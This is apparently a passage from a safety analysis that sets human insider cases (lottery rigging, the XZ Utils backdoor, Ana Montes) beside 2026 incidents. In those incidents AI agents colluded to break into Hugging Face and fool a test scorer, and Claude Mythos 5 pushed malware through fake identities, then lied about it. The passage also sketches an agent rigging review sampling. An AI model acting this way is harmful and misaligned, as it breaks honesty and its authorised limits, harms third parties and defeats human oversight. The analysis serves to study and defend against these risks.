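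| Possible draws | Chance of winning with 200 tickets | Cost of a certain win |
|---|---|---|
| 29,144,841 | About 1 in 146,000 | $29.1 million |
| 20,000 | 1 in 100 | $20,000 |
| 200 | Certain | $200 |

A player in an honest game would have had to buy millions of different tickets to be sure of winning the jackpot of about $16.5 million. The rigged game had only 200 possible draws, so one person could buy all the tickets needed in an afternoon.

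Other players would have had no reason to notice. A ticket with randomly chosen numbers would very rarely match one of the 200 combinations that could still win, but if it did, it would have a 1 in 200 chance, so the overall chance of winning with random numbers would still be 1 in 29 million. The winning numbers would also look as random as any others. To spot the pattern, someone would have had to compare draws from the same few dates over several years.

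### Guarding the machines he had rigged

The association relied on Tipton to protect the generators from tampering, and he inspected security at the offices of state lotteries. Unlike the attacker in the XZ Utils case, who had to earn a maintainer's role from outside, Tipton already had his employer's trust and a routine reason to handle the machines.

He says he did it for the challenge. Newser's *Hijacked Code Let Lottery Fraudster Win $24M* (2018) traces the idea to a conversation with a coworker in 2005 about "secret numbers". But he then used the code for six years, and people close to him collected large prizes.

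Tipton's helpers did the parts of the job he could not do openly. His brother Tommy, a justice of the peace in Texas, won the Colorado prize, and a company owned by his friend Robert Rhodes claimed the one in Wisconsin. Tipton says he made only about $351,000 from the scheme, which would be less than a sixth of the winnings.

Of the earlier cases, only the Akhter brothers' involved people working together. We can't estimate from these cases how often insiders collude, but one plausible reason the Hot Lotto fraud differed from most of them is that a fraudster often needs another person to receive the money, whereas someone who only wants to destroy a database can do it alone.

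### How the helpers gave him away

The legal research service midpage (2017) summarises the Iowa Supreme Court's account of the investigation in *State v. Tipton*. Someone bought the winning Hot Lotto ticket in Des Moines on 23 December 2010, six days before the draw, and the shop's security system recorded the buyer's image and voice. Nobody collected the prize for almost a year. In November 2011, investigators learned of Phillip Johnston, who turned out to be a decoy claimant. A trust then claimed the jackpot on 29 December, a year after the draw, but withdrew its claim four weeks later.

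Giving up $16.5 million to stay anonymous was bound to look suspicious. Investigators interviewed Johnston in August 2013. In June 2014 they tried to interview contacts in Texas but failed, and that October they released the shop's recording to the public.

Tipton's job gave him access to the generators and also made his voice familiar to lottery staff in several states. An employee of the Maine lottery recognised the voice as that of a man who had carried out a security audit at the office, according to Reader's Digest's *This Man Rigged the Lottery Five Times Before He Got Caught*. A web developer at the Iowa lottery, who had worked with Tipton for years, recognised it too.

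Once investigators had Tipton's name, they could look for people he knew among the winners of other draws. His brother's prize had attracted no attention for almost nine years because nobody had reason to connect a winner in Colorado with a security director in Iowa. The helpers therefore protected Tipton only until he became a suspect, when their names became evidence against him.

Prosecutors still had trouble proving that he had tampered with the machines. They could show that he had access to the generators on 20 November 2010 and that the camera footage had gaps, but the old machines had since been wiped. A jury convicted him in July 2015 of tampering with lottery equipment and trying to redeem the ticket by fraud.

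The Iowa Supreme Court threw out both convictions in June 2017. It ruled that the state had filed the tampering charge too late and had not investigated diligently enough to earn an extension (Laird, 2017, *Supreme Court's lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement*). It sent the other charge back for a new trial.

The ruling did not free Tipton. He had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin that month and agreed to plead guilty in Iowa to ongoing criminal conduct, a charge covering the wider scheme (Boshart, 2017, *Plea deal reached in lottery scam that included Iowa, other states*). In August 2017, a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison and ordered him to repay more than $2 million. His brother served a 75-day jail sentence for theft. Tipton left prison on parole in 2022 and has sued in Iowa, claiming that he pleaded guilty under pressure.

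### AI agents on a message board

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program and had to break into it through one specified flaw.

Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of them have never been solved by any model. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

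*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account. Two of the three work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the records. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. On 8 July, an agent stuck on its task left a message there asking for ideas, and others replied. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

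The agents divided up the work. One found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them for the rest. Another got the company's servers to run its commands, then helped coordinate the attack. An agent with an unusually large budget gave out hundreds of assignments on other projects, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help others.

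By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July and announced this the next day.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes in the software store since May. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, but decided the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the volume of agent activity crashed the store. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and the people leading the response did not realise how important the agents' communication was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new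 message board a day later.

### What is still disputed

Agents had been exchanging messages since May, but the ones that carried out the main attack on Hugging Face only started running in July. In the early notes OpenAI described, agents asked for files they needed for other tasks. Fortune (2026), reporting on a talk by OpenAI staff, said the agents had "worked together for months" before the attack, but that does not mean they spent months planning it.

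OpenAI and the outside investigators also disagree about motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The scorer did not read the agents' transcripts, but the agents believed it would, and that it would reject a correct answer obtained by cheating.

Both motives appear in the agents' written reasoning. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work. In the investigators' analysis, the scorer was the main interest for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' work for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, so the exact proportions are less certain than the finding that motives were mixed.

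It is also unclear how much the group influenced its members' behavior. Some agents justified continuing by saying that their peers were doing it, but Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI attributes the cooperation to training in which agents used an official tool to work together. Its review found that they also learned to communicate through unofficial channels when the tool was unavailable, and that training sometimes rewarded this. Wijk and colleagues did not test that explanation, which was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

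OpenAI withheld some information about how it trained and used the research model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also notes that the company has not disclosed everything. The missing training details would help show whether other models are likely to behave the same way. Some evidence already suggests that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs.

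OpenAI says its normal safeguards would have flagged the attack. It also says that in a later experiment, the instructions and software it uses in its products made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely. This is encouraging for ordinary customers but less reassuring about work inside an AI company, where researchers sometimes turn safeguards off to measure what a model can do.

### Why copies are not like accomplices

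Tipton had to rely on a few people he already knew, and any of them might have talked. Suppose that each of three helpers has a 10% chance of going to the police, and that they decide independently. The chance that all three stay silent is 0.9³, or about 73%. For 700 helpers, even a 1% chance each would make silence almost impossible:

0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009, or about 0.09%

But Wijk and colleagues found that no agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it. One of them reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

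The calculation fails for AI agents because their decisions are not independent. About 95% of those involved were copies of one model working on similar tasks. If one copy doesn't treat reporting as part of its job, most of the others probably won't either. Adding people to a conspiracy raises the risk of exposure because people differ, but adding another copy of the same model may raise it very little.

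Copies can still behave differently when they have seen different things. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and took no part in it. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, and the agent that had suggested the plan accepted the veto. Agents also overwrote each other's work, and some began signing their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. These exceptions did little to slow the attack.

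The similarity between copies could also help a developer, because if training made one copy reliably report suspicious messages, most of the others would probably do so too. The agents in July had no obvious way to contact a person, so giving them a way to do so would be a sensible start.

The agents had no prize to share, unlike Tipton's helpers, who expected money. In the same sample of 100 agents, 21 cited helping their peers or the group as a reason for joining. An employer looking for payments or personal relationships between conspirators would find neither among AI agents, but could read their messages and reasoning.

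Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts because, they say, they could not have examined so much material in the time available without AI. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, so its job was something like Tipton's, in that it was helping to examine a system that it might have had reason to protect. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they acknowledge that it often adopted the attackers' point of view and that they might have missed deception.

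### How the risk reports treat collusion

None of Anthropic's eight pathways is about models working together. Anthropic discusses collusion in its February 2026 report, under the heading "Limited opportunity for collusion", as part of its argument that Claude could not undermine the tests of its own alignment. It treats collusion there as something that could weaken other evidence, not as a route to catastrophic harm.

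Collusion could reasonably be left off the list, because it is a way of carrying out a harmful plan, and models could use it in any of the pathways. Listing it separately might only count the same harm twice.

But in that case, the assessment of each pathway needs to allow for it. Anthropic rates pathways partly by how often a model would have to misbehave, and cooperating copies could divide those acts among themselves and make difficult ones easier. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long time.

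Anderson finds Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of present risk broadly reasonable. He thinks it underestimates the danger that many copies will go wrong together, and he expects some of its arguments to weaken as developers train more agents in groups.

The July attack is limited evidence for a more dangerous kind of collusion. The agents filled a shared system with messages and seldom tried to hide from people, although they often tried to get around automated checks. Copies that needed to stay hidden for months would find it harder to collude. But OpenAI saw signs of the message board in June and let the tests continue, so these agents did not need to be especially secretive.

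### The verdicts

| Entry | Tipton, Multi-State Lottery Association | AI agents, OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Role and access | Security director with access to the generators he protected | Agents in a security test, with access to a shared software store |
| Damage | Rigged draws in several states | Stolen data and code; compromised servers |
| One act or many | Hidden code, then repeated use over six years | Many acts over several days |
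| Alone or with others | With his brother, a friend and other associates | About 700 agents in the attack |
| Aim | Money; the challenge, by his own account | To cheat on the test |
| Time to discovery | Almost nine years from the first rigged draw to his identification | 12 days from the first July message until OpenAI linked its agents to the attack |
| Discovery | Suspicious claims on a jackpot, then a recognised voice | Hugging Face's own detection, then alerts at OpenAI |
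| Nearest AI category | Code backdoors for future models | Targeted sabotage of safety research |
| Coverage verdict | Partly named | Partly named |

The backdoor pathway describes most of what Tipton did to the generators. He planted a weakness that he could use later and that other people were unlikely to find. But Anthropic ties that pathway to helping future AI models, and the pathway doesn't cover helpers like the relatives and friends who collected the prizes. The list also has no separate category for abusing a job protecting the system.

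Of the OpenAI agents' actions, their attempt to corrupt the test is the closest match. ExploitGym measures a dangerous ability, so tampering with its results would be targeted sabotage of safety research. That pathway does not cover the intrusion into another company or the unauthorised cooperation that made it possible. The pathway on other AI developers fits less well, because the agents were looking for information, not trying to spoil Hugging Face's research.

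An AI model could use both of Tipton's tactics in a way that matters for Claim 7, Anthropic's claim of sufficiency. Suppose a developer reviews a random sample of its AI agents' work, and an AI agent maintains the software that chooses the sample. If that agent made the choice predictable and shared its predictions, other copies of the model could misbehave when they knew nobody would check. The reviewers would still see what looked like a random sample, and its good results would give them false confidence. Having people or an unrelated system choose the sample would remove that opportunity.

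## XZ Utils: earning the role of maintainer

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, and many versions of Linux include its software library. Lasse Collin designed the file format with help from others between 2005 and 2008 and maintained the project as an unpaid hobby. In 2022, he began sharing control with a volunteer known as Jia Tan. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on other people's computers without logging in.

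Jia Tan spent more than a year earning the kind of trust that Eddie Tipton's job already gave him.

### What a maintainer can do

Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, to an open-source project, but a maintainer decides which patches to accept and publishes the releases. Distributions such as Debian and Fedora, which combine thousands of programs into a complete Linux system, pass those releases on to users. The maintainer of a small library can therefore put code on a huge number of computers whose owners have never heard of the library.

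According to The Intercept (2024), Jia Tan could add code to XZ Utils without anyone's approval. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), explains that Jia Tan had access only to the parts of the project hosted on GitHub. Collin alone controlled the main website and the copy of the code he kept there, so he had somewhere safe to move the project after the attack. But Jia Tan could create and sign releases, which was enough to carry it out.

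### From first patch to co-maintainer

The software engineer Russ Cox reconstructed the events in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Jia Tan sent a first patch on 29 October 2021 and another a month later. These patches and the ones that soon followed seem harmless even in retrospect.

In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar complained that Collin had not accepted one of Jia Tan's patches, although he had already accepted four others. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologised for his slowness and said Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. On 7 June, Kumar wrote that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer". Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Two weeks later, Ens expressed sympathy, then suggested that Collin hand over one of the two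 versions. By 29 June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else online, even in stolen data. Cox thinks someone probably invented these people to push Collin into giving up control. Their effect is hard to judge, because Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan when only the earliest complaints had arrived, and he did need help.

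Jia Tan was adding code directly by the end of December 2022 and published a first release in March 2023, almost a year before the backdoor.

### The backdoor and its discovery

Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024 and published it in version 5.6.0 the next day. Debian put that version into its development system within two days. Jia Tan also emailed a Fedora developer to get it into the next Fedora release.

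The attacker soon had reason to hurry, because on 29 February a programmer proposed an unrelated cleanup of another Linux component that would apparently have made the backdoor useless. The backdoor was also causing errors in a tool developers use to check programs. Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls a misdirection, and then a revised backdoor in version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Later that month, an account that had contributed to XZ Utils in 2023 asked Debian to adopt the new version, and other unfamiliar accounts supported the request. Debian adopted it on 27 March.

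By then, a developer named Andres Freund had been noticing odd behaviour on Debian's development system for weeks. Remote logins used too much processing power (Freund, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, 2024) and took longer than usual (Hackaday, *Security Alert*, 2024). Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but traced the problem to XZ Utils itself. He alerted Debian privately on 28 March, 33 days after the first bad release, and told the public the next day.

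The backdoor had reached development versions of Debian and Fedora and the test edition of Fedora 40. Collin published clean releases two months later.

Freund found the backdoor because it slowed something down. Most of the sabotage in the 2005 study by Keeney and colleagues was also discovered because something visibly went wrong. The people who had the best chance to review the code had missed the backdoor. Collin may even have approved one harmful change. Cox's timeline lists him as the person who added a late February patch containing a small error that disabled a security feature. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the error, and sees no sign that he was involved in the attack.

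### Why this is an insider case

Nobody employed Jia Tan, so the case is an awkward fit for CERT's definition of an insider. But Collin had authorised Jia Tan to publish releases, and Jia Tan used that authority to corrupt them. That makes it insider sabotage under the broader definition, which depends on access rather than a contract. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source industry body, also treats Jia Tan as an insider in its catalogue entry, *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*.

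One could equally describe Jia Tan as an outsider who got in by deception, but Jia Tan was already an insider when adding the backdoor. If the plan existed from the start, the case is an exception to Martin and Mercer's observation that most known insiders turn harmful only after they join.

No public evidence establishes who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or a group. Freund considered whether someone had broken into an honest maintainer's computer, but judged this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists (quoted the same day in Delalande, 2024). Those discussions make a brief break-in implausible, but they don't establish whether the same person controlled the account in 2021.

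Investigators also looked at the time zones attached to Jia Tan's changes, a few of which seemed inconsistent with the rest. Colomar (2024) concluded that the discrepancy was a misleading clue. The remaining changes consistently used the time zone eight hours ahead of Greenwich, which includes China. This is weak evidence of Jia Tan's location, since users can set their computers to any time zone. Neither Jia Tan nor Collin answered The Intercept's questions. Collin has been writing a longer account of how the backdoor got into the releases.

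### Why good work proved so little

Jia Tan did useful work on XZ Utils, earned trust, gained authority over the project and then misused it. Only the last of these four steps required a change to the software that a reviewer would have rejected. The fake supporters sent impatient emails, but such emails from strangers are normal in open-source work.

Good work is poor evidence of good intentions if a patient attacker would do equally good work. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 new volunteers plans an attack, and that these attackers write patches as good as everyone else's. After a hundred good patches from one volunteer, the chance that he or she is an attacker is still 1 in 1,000. It may even rise, because an attacker has a stronger reason to stay. If half the attackers but only 5% of the honest volunteers are still contributing two years later, the proportion of attackers among those who remain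 is:

(0.001 × 0.5) ÷ (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.01, or about 1 in 100

These numbers are invented, and the true proportion of attackers is probably far lower. A long record does show competence, and it helps to rule out attackers who are careless or in a hurry. Projects with one tired maintainer and no budget have little other evidence to judge by. But the record cannot replace checking what the trusted person does next, and in most projects people stop checking because they trust that person.

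### Claude Mythos 5 and a real maintainer

In July 2026, an AI model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by a much quicker route. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could attack a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

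AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the most serious run, Mythos 5 first failed to solve the task within the rules. It then found that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, and searched for a project from which that machine might download software. It chose a project whose developers had no connection to the test.

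Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created false identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The Record reports that when a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, Mythos 5 claimed to have included it by accident and arranged more fake endorsements, timed to look like independent opinions. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented such harm.

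In August, AISI could not tell how far Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. The model had called them "personas", which suggested it thought they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

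With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually answered correctly when asked directly whether the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an instruction would normally appear in the task itself, not in a summary. They conclude that the evidence supports "motivated reasoning", in which a model wrongly convinces itself that its approach is acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file.

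It would be more comforting if the model had mistaken people for simulations, because a developer could fix that by making the facts clearer. These experiments suggest that clearer facts might change how the model answers but not how it acts.

### Anthropic's response

On the day AISI published its report, Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to test capable AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, also covered break-ins during other tests. In it, Anthropic blamed poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and it now asked testers to confirm that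 each task had a solution, tell the model explicitly what was off limits, and monitor every run in real time.

By October, Anthropic was calling the incident "a serious failure of alignment". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs. Constantin reports that newer Claude models began the same attack far less often when Anthropic replayed the situation. This is encouraging, but a model may behave better because it suspects it is being tested, which Järviniemi and colleagues think partly explains the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models from other developers are not always safer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

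AI agents have also put pressure on maintainers outside tests. Anthropic describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### Does the backdoor pathway cover this?

Both attacks used fake supporters. The ones around Jia Tan asked Collin to trust a person with a good record, long before there was any malicious code to examine, whereas the ones Mythos 5 created asked a maintainer to approve code that the maintainer could inspect and reject.

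| Entry | Jia Tan, XZ Utils | Claude Mythos 5, AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| Role and access | Volunteer, then co-maintainer able to publish releases | Agent in a security test, with internet access but no role in the project |
| Damage | Backdoor in two releases | None found; the maintainer refused the code |
| One act or many | Two bad releases after years of preparation | Many acts over a few days |
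| Alone or with others | Unknown; several names, probably false | One agent with several false identities in the main attack |
| Aim | Unknown, beyond gaining access to other computers | To solve the test |
| Time to discovery | 33 days from the first bad release; 29 months from the first patch | At most about three days |
| Discovery | Slow logins | A GitHub user's warning; unusual network traffic at AISI |
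| Nearest AI category | Code backdoors for future models | Code backdoors for future models |
| Coverage verdict | Partly named | Partly named |

Anthropic's backdoor pathway covers inserting a hidden weakness, the last step of the XZ Utils attack. As in Tipton's case, the pathway only partly matches because it is limited to weaknesses meant for later AI models. It also does not cover winning authority over the people who decide what code to accept. Anthropic's only pathway centred on influencing people's decisions concerns major governments.

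A defender of the list could reply that it should not include the earlier steps. Developers want models to do good work, so a category that covered good work would flag every useful model. The developer also decides what a model may do and can often read its reasoning, whereas Collin had no access to Jia Tan's private plans. A model that waited for years would have to hide its aim the whole time. The first claim in Anthropic's August 2026 report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities of this sort.

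But developers do rely on records of good behavior. The same report also claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, widespread misalignment unlikely in the current ones. METR likewise based some of its confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 on the weeks of public use without a major incident. Such evidence is useful for ruling out a model that misbehaves whenever it can, but much less useful for ruling out one that behaves well until it has more authority.

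This matters for Claim 7 because someone who gains authority over a project can bypass the review that makes a backdoor difficult to insert. Suppose an AI agent writes reliable code for a year, and its developer then lets it approve changes by other agents. A backdoor that previously had to get past a human reviewer would then need only the agent's approval. The developer can watch for a promotion more easily than for the intention behind it, so it could check the agent more closely each time it gains a permission, and keep an independent reviewer for important code however good the agent's record is.

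Trust can also pass from one agent to another. During AISI's test, an agent left instructions for reusing its GitHub accounts, and later agents found and used them. Those accounts were only days old and had no useful reputation. An account with two years of useful patches would have been much more valuable, and successive agents could build one without any of them running for two years.

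## Ana Montes: an analyst who could shape government decisions

Ana Montes was the senior Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and worked for Cuban intelligence from 1985 until her arrest in September 2001. Like Jia Tan, she earned trust through years of good work. Jia Tan put a backdoor in software that other people could inspect, but Montes wrote assessments and briefed officials, so any sabotage would have been in her judgements.

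Montes admitted to spying, but whether she distorted the government's decisions is much less certain. She counts as a saboteur under the broad definition of insider sabotage only if she did, because an organisation can keep working normally while someone passes on its secrets.

### The DIA's Cuba expert

The fullest public account is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). It draws on 78 interviews and more than 250,000 pages of documents, but the published version is heavily redacted. Cuban intelligence recruited Montes in late 1984, while she worked at the Justice Department. She was angry about US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and said she would have refused payment. She travelled secretly to Cuba in March 1985 and joined the DIA that September.

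Montes took over the Cuba portfolio in February 1993. Many DIA managers said she was the person they turned to for difficult jobs. Many Defense Department officials thought of her as "Ms. Cuba", though analysts elsewhere in US intelligence rated her less highly. She represented the DIA in meetings with other agencies and received one of the highest awards in US intelligence for her work on Cuba.

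Montes knew that guards searched bags at random, so she decided never to take classified documents out of the building. She memorised what she read and met a Cuban handler every two or three weeks, usually at a restaurant in the Washington area.

### A colleague's warning

On 24 February 1996, Cuban fighter jets shot down two planes belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group, killing four people. Montes had arranged a meeting for the day before between US officials and the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank that had just taken several retired American officers to Cuba. Around 25 February, a think tank representative told the press that the US government shared the blame for the deaths.

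One of Montes's colleagues suspected that Cuban intelligence had planned this sequence to influence American opinion, and that Montes had helped. He knew that she opposed US policy towards Cuba. He had also heard that, while working on the crisis at the Pentagon, she had taken a phone call, become agitated and left early.

He reported his concerns in April, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, and a DIA security agent interviewed Montes on 13 November. She answered every question satisfactorily. Other officials who knew about the meeting confirmed her account of it, and the agent could not substantiate the allegation. A routine review of her security clearance, completed by March 1997, raised no concerns either.

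The colleague was right that Montes was working for Cuba, but the agent could test little of his evidence. An analyst had good reason to arrange a meeting with people who had just returned from the country she studied. One of her supervisors also defended her attendance at academic discussions of Cuba, saying that exposure to different ways of thinking made people better analysts.

### How investigators identified her

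The evidence that exposed Montes came from Cuban radio messages that US intelligence had decrypted. Mark Kelton, a former CIA deputy director for counterintelligence, describes the clues in a review of a memoir by the FBI agent Peter Lapp (Kelton, in *Book Review*). The messages referred to an unnamed agent who had visited the US base at Guantanamo Bay, bought a laptop and used a system called SAFE.

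Investigators first thought the agent most likely worked at the CIA. Dinges describes in *The Perfect Spy Was a Cuban Agent* how an analyst at the National Security Agency became frustrated with the FBI's progress and took the messages to the DIA herself. Chris Simmons, a counterintelligence officer there, recognised SAFE as the DIA's database of analysts' reports. Once investigators were looking at DIA staff, they used the other clues to identify Montes.

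The FBI watched Montes for months, hoping she would lead them to other Cuban agents. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the DIA was about to give her access to information about possible bombing targets in Afghanistan. According to Stars and Stripes (2022), the DIA's director called the FBI and demanded her arrest. The FBI arrested her at DIA headquarters on 21 September.

None of the clues in the messages came from anything Montes had written for the US government. One counterintelligence official told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

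The FBI announced that Montes was charged with conspiring to deliver national defence information to Cuba. She pleaded guilty in March 2002 and received a 25-year sentence. Prosecutors did not need to show that she had misled American officials, so her conviction does not establish whether she did.

### Did she slant her assessments?

Michelle Van Cleave led US counterintelligence when the government completed its assessment of the damage Montes had done. She told Congress that Montes had influenced estimates about Cuba through conversations with colleagues (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Cuba's Global Network of Terrorism, Intelligence, and Warfare*, 2012). Her opening statement gave no example of this.

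Kelton writes that colleagues later recalled a bias towards the Castro government in some of Montes's judgements, which people had apparently treated as honest disagreement at the time. These recollections are weak evidence, because people who learn that a coworker was a spy probably remember old arguments differently.

The damage assessment might have shown whether Montes put disinformation in her reports. An unnamed DIA official told The Washington Times (2003) that investigators were checking some of her hundreds of reports for it. But the assessment's official terms, as the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General describes them, focused on which secrets she might have given to Cuba.

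Much of the public argument concerns a report that Congress requested in late 1997. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *The Cuban Threat to U.S. National Security* (1998) concluded that Cuba did "not pose a significant military threat" to the United States or its neighbours. The Washington Times (2001) cited a report that Montes had played a key role in the assessment of Cuba's military. The Center for a Free Cuba, an advocacy group, considers her an agent of influence and says she drafted a Pentagon report in 1997.

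A former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote in the Miami Herald that Congress had routinely received reports influenced by Montes that "falsely concluded" there was no need for concern about the Castro government. The former chair assumed that this conclusion was wrong, but much of the evidence suggests that it was right.

The Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Cuba had cut the size and budget of its military by about half after it lost Soviet aid. Cuba had no working submarines and probably fewer than two dozen usable MiG fighters. The CIA, the State Department's intelligence bureau, the National Security Agency and the US military's Southern Command contributed to the assessment. Dinges points out that similar views later became mainstream in Washington and helped restore diplomatic relations in 2015.

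The report also found that Cuban intelligence operations against the United States had lost little of their capability, and that Cuba had the expertise for at least early research on biological weapons. A Cuban agent would presumably have preferred to leave out both findings.

If Van Cleave is right, agreement from other agencies is less reassuring, because Montes may have influenced the colleagues who agreed with her. But she could not have changed the number of working submarines Cuba had by influencing colleagues, so the judgement about Cuba's conventional forces was probably sound, regardless of who drafted it.

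Other judgements in the report were harder to check. One was that Cuba was unlikely to attack American protesters, because it had shown restraint at exile ceremonies since the 1996 shootdown. Defense Secretary William Cohen, however, wrote in his covering letter to the Senate, the Department of Defense's *Text of Transmittal Letter* (1998), that Cuba had miscalculated before and that he remained concerned about its spying and its potential to produce biological agents.

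Montes also had a practical reason to be accurate, because an obviously slanted report could have lost her the access that made her useful to Cuba. According to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, she tried hard not to write or say anything that she could not support with available intelligence. She may still have slanted some judgements, but neither Van Cleave's statement nor Kelton's review identifies an assessment that she falsified.

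### Why a slanted judgement leaves little trace

An analyst can mislead a reader without writing anything false. She can cite the reports that support one view, mention the others briefly and sound a little more confident than the evidence allows. Honest analysts also have to decide what to include and how confident to sound, so a reviewer who finds a questionable choice learns little about why the analyst made it.

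The reviewer also usually knows less about the subject than the analyst. To correct Montes, a manager would have had to overrule the agency's leading expert on Cuba. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2023) argues that she also benefited from confirmation bias, because officials wanted to hear that Cuba needed little of their attention and she told them so. People tend to check welcome conclusions less carefully, although those conclusions can be correct.

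Comparing an analyst's forecasts with later events takes a lot of data. Suppose an analyst gives a 45% chance to events that really have a 50% chance of happening. After 400 such forecasts, the standard error, which measures how far the observed rate is likely to differ from the true one by luck, would be:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

The five-point slant would then be twice the standard error, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. Few analysts make 400 forecasts about one country that anyone can check later.

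An AI model is easier to test in this respect. Its users can ask it hundreds of questions in an afternoon, or change the name of the country in a report and see whether the assessment changes. They can often also read its reasoning. However, a model that recognises such a test may answer more carefully than usual.

AI advice could also weaken a check that the 1998 report went through. Analysts at several agencies had a chance to disagree with Montes. If those agencies all used the same AI model to draft their comments, the comments might agree because they shared the model's slant.

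### Can AI models change officials' minds?

Experiments have shown that conversations with AI models can change people's opinions. Anthropic expects that a model would have to be subtle to sabotage government decisions without raising concern. But Montes could argue openly for a conclusion, because that was her job, and only had to hide whom she was working for. An AI adviser could likewise recommend a policy openly and conceal only its reason for doing so.

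Experiments on ordinary users do not show how officials would respond to such advice. Officials who know a subject well and have other advisers should be harder to influence than ordinary users. But on an obscure question, they may have no opinion yet and no time to form one on their own. An adviser could also affect their decision without persuading them, by leaving out the one report that would have worried them.

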